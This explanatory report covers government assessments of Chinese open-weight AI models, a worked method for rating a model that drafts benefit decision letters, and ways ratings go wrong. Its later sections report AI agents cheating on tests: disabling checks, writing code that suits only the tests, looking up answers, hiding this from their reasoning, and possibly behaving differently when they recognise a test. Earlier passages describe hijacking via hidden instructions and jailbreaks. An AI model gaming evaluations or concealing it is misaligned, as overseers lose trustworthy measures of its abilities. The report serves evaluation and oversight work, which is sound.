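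CAISI points out that V4 did noticeably worse than the American models on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security puzzles. This may be because DeepSeek trained V4 on public tests or very similar material, which would make its public scores overstate its ability. The software results fit this explanation, since V4 was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on the held-out one.

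But fixing a bug and rewriting a whole program are different jobs, and V4 may be worse at the second. The security puzzles are public too, so secrecy cannot explain V4's poor result there. A better experiment would use old and new versions of the same kind of task. If Chinese models' scores fell further than American models' on the new version, that would be good evidence of training on the test.

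DeepSeek could also complain that CAISI chose tests on which American models do well. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. But a set fixed in advance can still favour some skills over others, and giving mathematics more weight would have raised V4's score. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench for badly designed tasks as they can a public benchmark, though CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of it.

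The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that benchmark scores are effectively a ceiling on how good an open-weight model is, because nearly everything else about it, apart from speed and price, will be worse than you would expect from the scores. But UK AISI says that its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for the best way to prompt and equip each one. Both could be right, since Mowshowitz is writing about quality in ordinary use and UK AISI is writing about the most that a model can do.

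### GLM-5.2: four findings in one report

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more useful to a buyer because it reports separately on overall capability, cyber capability, agent hijacking and safeguards. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its work on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber capability it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, about the same as DeepSeek V4 and well below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had scored in May.

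CAISI's "overall" scores for May and July cover different mixtures of skills, so the drop in the gap from eight months to six doesn't show that China is catching up by a month every month. The July results leave out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and add a test of hacking.

Small choices in the set-up also affect scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. A drop of that size would have put it below all the American models in the report on at least two of the three tests.

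The hijacking tests are the most relevant for an employer screening CVs. They put the model in a simulated office, where it reads emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain hidden instructions from an attacker. CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places, and none worked on GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to generate attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered just one malicious task and one hiding place, so CAISI sensibly says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

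The findings on safeguards are mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for a working attack on real software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results apply to the unmodified model.

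None of this counts toward the ability score. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with some of their safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. This is the right choice for estimating danger, but less so for advising customers. A security company that buys the public version of Opus 4.8 may find that it refuses some of the tasks that contributed to its score.

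### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's reports on Chinese models continued after a June 2026 order to stop publishing. In July, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and awards points for each step towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

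| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins | Not stated | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 on both tests but well behind the best American models. It averaged 17 steps but completed every step in one attempt, which would worry a defender more than the average. The simulated network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies. As with GLM-5.2, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

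Kimi K3's cyber ability score came only from ExploitBench because of how the evaluators had to host the model. Every other model's score came from a wider range of tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a larger margin of error. That margin can account for having fewer tasks, but not for how K3 would have done on kinds of hacking that the evaluators did not test.

The same benchmark can produce two official figures. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% (standard error 0.9) in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference is too small to change the ranking here, but it would be big enough to reverse the order of two closely matched products.

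Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains come from further training. CAISI assessed this model too and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November.

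In the developer's figures, how GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends on the kind of hacking tested. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and verifying flaws, just above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%.

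Outside tests support the view that GLM-5.3 is a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A hacking score does not measure whether a model follows instructions, which an employer would want to know.

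### Why a lag in months is hard to interpret

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on 70 short security tasks, but nearly seven months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. UK AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models.

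A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models were improving. A model 400 points behind the best American models has a lag of eight months if they gain 50 points a month, but only four if they gain 100. Progress is not steady, either. GPT-5.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.6 and scored 261 points higher.

The House committees concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied partly on an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month gap is hardly different from a six-month one. The more important change is that anyone can now download a model with this level of skill, which would matter just as much if American models had since moved another year ahead.

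The lag doesn't help most buyers choose a model. DeepSeek V4 was rated "eight months behind" overall, but it matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one of the mathematics tests and scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 could have served a tutoring company just as well as GPT-5.5, but it would have been a poor choice for a company with old programs to rewrite.

Even within one domain, the gap between two models can depend on the test. In CAISI's July report, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were nearly equal on ExploitBench, at 38% and 41%. On the security puzzles, which also test hacking, Opus 4.8 scored 48% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A single cyber grade would show which model did better on the mix of tests, but a buyer usually has one job in mind.

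## How would a rating for one task in one setting be built?

Suppose two public benefits offices, North and South, want the same language model to draft their decision letters. After a caseworker decides each application, the model reads the file and writes a letter giving the result, the amount, the reasons and how to appeal. The offices, the models and all the figures about them are invented, but the methods are real. Many come from guidance that NIST and other government evaluators issued in 2026.

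### The task and the system

A rater has to decide what to measure before collecting any data. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, starts with this step. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how people will use the results, and whether each benchmark measures the skill directly or is only a proxy. A test of general writing ability would be a proxy here, because a model can write well and still give the wrong appeal deadline.

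*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar guidance to outside testers. Its publisher, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. NAAIMES asks testers to define the skill precisely, list what the definition leaves out, and measure any component skills separately. For the benefits offices, a letter might count as correct if its result, amounts, dates, reasons and appeal instructions all match the file and the applicant could understand it. This definition leaves out whether the caseworker made the right decision. Copying the facts and explaining the reasons are separate skills, so the rater should record them separately.

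The rater also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Here the system includes one version of the model, the offices' instructions and templates, the files and benefit rules that the model can read, and anyone who checks the letters. At North, a reviewer reads and corrects every draft before it goes out, while South sends the drafts unchecked.

Government evaluators have not settled how to test a whole system like this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the network, meeting in San Diego in December 2025, agreed that evaluators should test systems as well as models but left the method open. Singapore's institute has since proposed a method, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Testers would identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment,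 and combine rule-based checks with marking by language models and by people. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach. In its four-stage method, an organisation designs a set of test "events" around its own goals. The benefits offices would need at least two such events, one for the model's drafts and one for North's reviewers.

### Which errors matter, and how much

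An office would rather have a hundred misplaced commas than one wrongly cancelled payment. The rater can make such judgements explicit by giving each kind of error a weight.

| Kind of error | Example | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The letter does not name the missing document, so the applicant has to phone | $10 |
| Serious | The letter gives the wrong amount or reason, which leads to an avoidable appeal | $200 |
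| Severe | The letter tells someone who is entitled to payments that they have stopped | $5,000 |

Model A gets 380 of 400 letters right. Of its 20 wrong letters, 16 have minor errors and 4 have serious ones, so they cost $960 in total, or $2.40 per letter tested. Model B gets 388 right, but 10 of its 12 wrong letters have serious errors. Its 12 wrong letters cost $2,020 in total, or $5.05 per letter tested. B is more accurate (97% against 95%), but its errors cost about twice as much.

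Researchers at Princeton University pointed out in their comments on AI 800-2 that ordinary accuracy scores count all failures equally, so they cannot distinguish an agent whose failures are harmless from one that occasionally does something irreversible. When the researchers read full records of agents doing customer service tasks, they found that the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, which the final scores had not shown.

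How much each kind of error matters depends on the deployment setting, so a rater should not decide this alone. NAAIMES gives the example of hiring software, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones. For the benefits letters, the offices can estimate what a phone call or an appeal costs them, but someone should also represent the applicants, who suffer most of the harm from a severe error.

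### Collecting the cases

The rater needs held-out cases, which it could take from files the offices closed last year, after removing personal details. Experienced caseworkers would agree on what each letter should have contained. A random sample resembles the ordinary workload but contains few unusual cases. If 2% of applicants need letters in Spanish, a sample of 400 will include about eight, too few to grade the model's Spanish. The rater can deliberately collect more such cases and give each one less weight in the overall figure.

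Someone also has to write and adjust the model's instructions. If they look at the 400 test cases while doing this, the instructions will come to fit those cases and the score will be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and most damaging mistakes in such work. It suggests exploring with two to five cases, then adjusting the instructions on 70–80% of the cases and keeping 20–30% for the final test. If the 400 test cases are to be 25% of the total, the offices would need 1,600 files. NAAIMES adds that the absolute number of cases usually matters more than the percentage, so an office with 20,000 files would not need 15,000 of them for adjustments.

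How much effort to put into the instructions depends on the purpose. A security evaluator wants to know the most a model can do and will work hard to elicit it. A benefits office wants to know how well the model will perform with instructions that its own staff can write and maintain. The network's members agree that evaluators may test either best-case performance or expected real-world use, depending on their objective. A rating usually tests expected real-world use, with the instructions printed alongside the result. If two models compete for the same contract, the rater should spend equal effort on the instructions for each, even if the final wording differs.

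### Choosing graders and checking that they agree

Graders can seem to agree closely when they hardly agree at all. Suppose two caseworkers mark the same 200 letters, and each passes 190 and fails 10. They agree on 188 letters, or 94%. But if each had picked 10 letters to fail at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, shows how small the improvement is:

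kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

Of the 16 letters that at least one caseworker failed, both failed only 4. The rater should find out why the caseworkers disagreed on the other 12 and rewrite the marking guide before testing any model.

Even graders who agree can be working from a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong for 1% of the 400 cases, those errors could account for four of Model A's 20 failures. The Princeton researchers found such errors in a customer service benchmark, and the errors made agents that had confidently solved a task look overconfident. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting success and failure.

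Marking by hand is slow, so the rater may want to use another language model as a judge. NAAIMES advises checking the judge against people on a representative sample of answers, and it mentions prediction-powered inference, a technique that uses this sample to correct the judge's results. For example, in the technique's simplest form, people and the judge both mark the same 400 letters. People fail 5% of them and the judge fails 3.5%, so the judge is too lenient by 1.5 percentage points. The judge then marks 3,000 more letters and fails 3.6%. Adding the 1.5 points gives a corrected estimate of 5.1%. The correction works only if the judge is equally lenient on the new letters, so a rater could not reuse it for another model whose smoother style hides its mistakes.

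Automatic marking can also distort the choice of what to measure because, as NAAIMES warns, it favours skills that machines can easily score. Software can compare the amount in a letter with the amount in the file, but it can't easily tell whether a worried applicant would understand why the office turned them down. Smith reports that, according to AI 800-2, automated benchmarks suit structured, verifiable and stable tasks but work less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

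### Running the tests

NAAIMES recommends starting with small runs to find faults before paying for the full test. The rater should keep complete records of the model's inputs and outputs, along with its version, settings and the company that hosted it, because the same model can have noticeably different abilities on different hosts. The rater should also turn off internet access unless the task needs it, because a model may look up the answers.

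A model can give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to reduce randomness, so the rater has to run each case more than once and choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting a letter right on each independent attempt. It will score 99.8% if the rater counts a case as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, but 17% if all five have to succeed. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works might want the higher figure. The benefits offices send the first draft, so the right figure for them is 70%.

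Repeated runs also show whether failures are predictable. If Model A always fails on the same 20 cases, and they all involve self-employed applicants, the offices can have a caseworker write those letters. If it fails on a different 20 each time, the offices can't know which letters to give to a caseworker. The Princeton researchers recommend repeated runs for this reason and used five per task in their study of 14 leading models. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. Those models are now old, but the finding is still a reason to measure reliability directly instead of assuming it improves with accuracy.

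### How certain is a score of 95%?

Model A got 380 of 400 letters right, or 95%. If an office requires at least 95%, it might suppose that the model has just passed. But a different 400 cases could easily have produced 375 or 385 correct letters. One common way to calculate the range of plausible values, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed score of 0.95, n is the 400 cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 92.4% to 96.7%. The model's true accuracy may well be below 95%, so the test has not shown that it meets the standard. The model would have to get at least 389 letters right for the whole interval to lie above 95%.

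The calculation assumes that the 400 cases are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose they come from 40 local areas, with ten cases from each, and letters from one area tend to share the same unusual housing rules. If the model misunderstands one area's rules, it may get several of that area's letters wrong at once. Ten cases from one area then provide less information than ten unrelated cases. Statisticians adjust for this with the formula:

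effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In this formula, m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the 400 cases provide only about as much information as 143 independent ones.

| | 400 independent cases | 40 groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample | 400 | 143 |
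| Interval around a score of 95% | 92.4% to 96.7% | 90.1% to 97.5% |
| Correct letters needed to show at least 95% | 389 | 395 |

A small test can also fail a good model. A model with a true accuracy of 97% would get at least 389 letters right slightly less than half the time, even if the cases were independent. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the rater would need about 815 independent cases, or nearly 2,300 if they came in groups like these. NAAIMES recommends doing this calculation, called a power analysis, before choosing the number of cases.

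Testers with small budgets have to cut something, and the network has not agreed on what. France's institute suggests first working out which results would change the user's decision, then starting with light tests and testing in more depth only where those find something. UK AISI's free tool optstop helps with part of this by continuing to test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise enough.

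### What NIST's statistical guidance adds

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a score of 95% could describe. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions. The benefits offices' rating should use generalized accuracy, because they have already sent last year's letters and want to know about next year's. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because the test cases are only a sample, so two models can differ clearly on the 400 cases without differing clearly on similar cases in general.

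Extra runs of the same cases can narrow this interval, but only if the failures are partly random. If Model A had a 5% chance of failing on every case, five runs of 400 independent cases would give as much information as one run of 2,000, and the margin of error would shrink from about two percentage points to one. If it always failed on the same 20 cases, the extra runs would not narrow the interval.

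AI 800-3 also tries generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the formula behind CAISI's ability score. They estimate each question's difficulty and separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. NIST tested the method on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions were sound, it gave scores similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about reading tables and a set about formal logic, but their results varied less between attempts at the same table question than between attempts at the same logic question. The average doesn't show that difference, which could determine whether a benefits office can route the difficult letters to staff.

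NIST also found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the difficulty the question writers assigned to each question was only weakly related to how hard it was for the models. If the same is true of benefits letters, North should not tell its reviewers to check only the cases that look hard to a caseworker.

### Errors too rare to see

Model A made no severe errors in 400 letters, but a model that makes one in 0.75% of letters would have a 5% chance of doing the same. At $5,000 per error, that rate would cost about $37 a letter, roughly 15 times the $2.40 cost of the errors the test did find. The test therefore gives the least information about the most expensive errors.

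To show with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below 0.1%, the rater needs enough clean trials that a model with a rate of 0.1% would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995

Under the "rule of three", the number of trials needed with no severe errors is about 3 divided by the limit, or 3,000 here. If the rater finds one severe error, it needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 trials without a severe error only 22% of the time.

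The 3,000 trials should be separate cases. If the rater ran 300 cases ten times each, the model might handle all of them well and still fail on a type of family that none of them included. Few offices could pay experts to mark 3,000 letters, but software can check for many of the worst errors, such as a letter that announces a refusal when the file records an approval. An office could then run the same checks on its live letters, and the checks would become part of the system that the rater grades. Where only an expert can recognise a severe error, the rater may have to enter "not shown".

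### Measuring the reviewers

Suppose Model A completes 3,000 further cases without a severe error but still makes other errors in about 5% of letters. If North's reviewers catch and correct 90% of those, 0.5% of North's letters go out with errors, compared with 5% at South. An office that sends 100,000 letters a year would send 500 with errors if it had North's reviewers and 5,000 without them.

The rater also has to measure the 90% catch rate. It could mix 100 letters with known errors into the reviewers' normal work. If they caught 90, the interval for the catch rate would run from about 83% to 94%. Even if the model's error rate were exactly 5%, the share of letters sent out with errors could be from 0.3% to 0.9%. The planted errors also have to resemble the model's own, because a reviewer who spots every wrong name may still miss a plausible but incorrect reason for a refusal.

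People may also check less carefully when a tool is usually right. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer may read 19 good drafts and then skim the twentieth, which contains the error. *Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation (HAISTE)*, a proposed standard from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, would have testers examine whether people notice when the AI is wrong and how its presence changes their performance. To measure how carefully people normally check, the rater would have to plant errors over weeks of ordinary work, because reviewers who know they are being watched for an afternoon will probably be unusually alert.

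North should also ask how well its staff would do the task without the model. NIST notes that many AI evaluations lack a human baseline, and it has asked which baselines would suit comparisons with people who use AI. The gain that people get from AI help is called "uplift". In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, NIST asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on SP 2400-801, a draft about how to evaluate uplift. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the federal government's new term for AI. The draft addresses a gap in the international guidance, since NAAIMES leaves uplift studies to other publications.

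An uplift study at North might randomly assign 800 applications. Caseworkers write 400 letters on their own and get 12 wrong (3%). For the other 400, they correct the model's drafts, and two wrong letters go out (0.5%). The improvement is 2.5 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.7 if the letters are independent. The model alone has an error rate of 5%, which is worse than a caseworker alone. North shouldn't reject it for that reason, because the model and a reviewer together do better than either alone. South would make its letters worse by using the model, because it has no reviewer to correct the drafts.

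If the same caseworkers write letters both with and without the model, they may pick up phrases or habits from its drafts that improve the letters they write alone. Assigning some caseworkers to use the model and others to work without it would prevent this. But letters by one caseworker tend to share the same faults, so the study would need many more caseworkers for the same precision. The rater should also record how long each letter takes, since North would gain accuracy but save no time if correcting a draft took as long as writing a letter.

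### Setting the grade and its limits

The rater should fix its thresholds before it sees any results, so that it cannot adjust them to suit a favoured product. Suppose it gives an A if fewer than 1% of letters are sent with errors, a B below 3%, a C below 10%, and no grade at 10% or above. It also requires every graded system to have a rate of severe errors below 0.1%. It uses the upper end of the interval for the error rate instead of the best estimate, to guard against a system earning a high grade by luck in a small test.

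| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate, allowing for groups | 5% (2.5% to 9.9%) | 5% (2.5% to 9.9%) |
| Reviewers' catch rate | 90% (83% to 94%) | No review |
| Letters that go out wrong | 0.5%, cautious limit 1.7% | 5%, cautious limit 9.9% |
| Severe errors in 3,000 further cases | None | None |
| Grade | B | C |

North's limit of 1.7% combines the highest plausible error rate with the lowest plausible catch rate. This is deliberately cautious, since both are unlikely to be true at once. North might well get an A after a larger test of the model and the reviewers.

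The grade should state the conditions of the test. According to Smith, AI 800-2 advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not apply results beyond their intended scope. The Princeton researchers want each claim to specify whether a person remains involved, because an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to help people but not to replace them. North's label might read, "Grade B for drafting English-language housing benefit letters with this version of the model and these instructions, when a trained caseworker reviews every draft." Letters in Spanish would need a separate result. The network's members agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, partly because safeguards may work differently in each.

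The label also needs an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and a list of changes that end it sooner. The list should include a new version of the model, new instructions and any change in benefit law. It should also include a cut in review time, which an office might not think of as a change to its AI system. If North kept the same model but gave its reviewers twice as many letters, and their catch rate fell to 50%, 2.5% of letters would go out wrong, five times the previous rate.

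The rater should publish enough for others to check its work. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, while withholding sensitive material and anything that would contaminate future tests. For the benefits letters, the rater could release its marking guide, error counts and a few invented sample cases, and keep the 400 real files private.

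### A grade, a pass mark or a profile?

NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret results, so a public rater would have to decide how to present them. A single grade is the quickest to use. A manager with an hour to choose a product can understand a B, and the network's members agree that the main findings should make sense to non-specialists. But a small difference in the results can change a grade. If Model A had got one more of the 400 letters wrong, South's cautious limit would have risen to 10.2% and South would have lost its C. The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. If the rater had required 2% for an A instead of 1%, North would have earned an A with the same results. Grades can also bunch at the top, as they have for car safety.

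A pass mark suits a yes-or-no decision, and an office can write it into a contract. It works best for severe errors, such as wrongly telling people that their payments have stopped, because good writing cannot make up for them. For ordinary errors it discards useful information, because a model that barely passes gets the same result as one that rarely fails.

A profile lists each result separately. The Princeton researchers propose separate scores for consistency, robustness to changes in wording or conditions, how well a system predicts its own failures, and how much harm its failures do. The network's members also want evaluators to report each evaluation separately. An office can then decide for itself how much each kind of error matters. From the error counts for Models A and B, it could work out that B is the better choice only if it considers a serious error less than about 2.3 times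 as bad as a minor one. The drawbacks are that the buyer has to do this work and a seller can advertise whichever result looks best.

The best rating for the benefits letters would probably combine a pass mark for severe errors with a profile of everything else. The profile could open with a grade for each of a few common arrangements, such as "every draft reviewed" and "no review". An office that resembles North could start from the grade for reviewed drafts, then use the profile to check whether its own reviewers are likely to catch the model's errors.

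## What can make a rating wrong or out of date?

A larger test would narrow the margin of error on North's Grade B, but it would not help if the model had trained on the test letters or found the answers during the test. A grade can also be too low because the rater set the model up badly, and a correct grade goes out of date once the model changes.

### Training on test data

A model that has seen test questions in training can answer them from memory. Suppose a model would get 70% of a test's questions right without having seen any of them, but it saw a fifth of them in training and gets all of those right. It scores 0.8 × 70% + 20%, or 76%. Another model that has seen none of the questions and scores 74% would rank lower, even though it would do better than the first model on a customer's new questions.

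A model can be trained on test questions without any dishonesty, because people copy public tests onto web pages and developers collect those pages in bulk for training. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as DeepSeek V4's weak result on CAISI's unreleased PortBench.

Keeping the questions secret works best when the rater runs the model on its own computers, as NIST does with face recognition software. A rater can do the same with an open-weight model, but a closed model normally runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, so the rater has to send the questions there. The developer may then see the questions, and although it wouldn't have the answers, it could pay experts to write them and train its next model on the result. This could bias comparisons between Chinese and American models, because CAISI can test DeepSeek's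 open-weight model without DeepSeek seeing the secret questions, while the developer of a closed American model might see them.

A rater can require developers to delete its questions, but it can't easily check that they have. Replacing the questions is safer but more expensive. The new questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so the rater has to keep some old questions to make the two rounds comparable, and those are the most likely to have leaked. The benefits offices close thousands of files a year that could supply new questions, so they would pay only for the marking.

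### Cheating during the test

An agent can also find the answers during the test, even if the test is newer than its training data. If North's rater left last year's decision letter in each case file, the model could copy the decision. A new applicant's file has no such letter, so the score would not measure how well the model handles real cases.

CAISI searched the records of its past agent tests for this kind of cheating, and NIST published the results in December 2025. The results are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

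| Benchmark | How agents got credit without doing the task | Share of test records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up newer code in which someone had already fixed the bug | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks, or wrote code that suited only the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (attacking software) | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

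Most of these rates are small, but they are averages across models. The 0.2% for disabled checks and similar tricks comes from five tasks, all of which CAISI traced to one OpenAI model, o4-mini. The tricks raised that model's score by about one percentage point and didn't raise the other four models' scores. One point can matter, since DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini were one point apart in CAISI's May 2026 results on the same benchmark. The CVE-Bench rate is high partly because that test had only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them.

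The models in CAISI's review are now old. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on newer ones in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* and found that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates count attempts, while CAISI's review counted successes, which it found were much less common than attempts. The rates therefore do not show that cheating has increased since that review.

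It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. UK AISI found no clear trend. CAISI's *Background* describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. More capable models generally cheated more on these versions. Both findings could be true, because skill at finding loopholes matters most when there is no other way to pass.

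Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. The models in UK AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to read the full record of what an agent did. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using several AI reviewers, telling them the intended solution, and having people check what they flag. UK AISI reviews records by hand for every capability result it publishes, which it says delays results. It also says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate an evaluation, and UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

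Cutting off the internet takes fewer resources. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' scores fell by about 15%. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. But cutting off access makes tests less realistic. If a benefits office's system normally looks up the current rules online, an offline test would not measure how well the system works in actual use.

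Evaluators can also write clearer rules. In one hacking test, CAISI told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a flaw, although it thought they could reasonably download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. A model that followed the instruction literally would have done worse than one that ignored it.

### When a low score is the tester's fault

An evaluator who gives a model poor instructions, broken tools or too little computing time will underestimate it. For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, UK AISI reviewed 6,390 records of agent tests and found problems that included refusals and faulty use of tools. A table of scores would show these as ordinary failures. The wording of a prompt can also affect the result, as it did for GLM-5.2 in mathematics.

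The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, shows how much work a good set-up can take. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. One agent does the work, a second criticises it as a demanding client would, and the first then revises it. The default budget was $50 per project, but Anthropic's Fable 5 got $150 because its tokens cost more and $50 would often have run out. The larger budget is fair for comparing what each model can do, but a client with only $50 to spend would want a different comparison.

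More computing time can also produce a score that few customers will see in practice. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest score at the time. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, notes that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. A caseworker waiting for a draft would probably use a faster, cheaper setting, and the score of 65 doesn't apply to that setting.

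Comparisons become unfair when only one model gets the better set-up. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. MindStudio, a software company, argues that this set-up may be realistic, since OpenAI's products may work the same way, but that the older models on OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions.

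A rater could test each model at several levels of effort and publish the score and cost of each, but this would be expensive. At $26.54 a task, five runs of 400 cases would cost about $53,000 for one model at one setting. Testing letters would cost far less than testing the index's tasks, but a rater of legal or engineering work might pay that much. It may make more sense to test the setting that most customers use and add a higher setting only where buyers would pay for it.

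### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models may behave more carefully when they are being tested. In 2026, developers reported in system cards, which describe new models' abilities and risks, that models sometimes show signs of knowing that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more of these signs.

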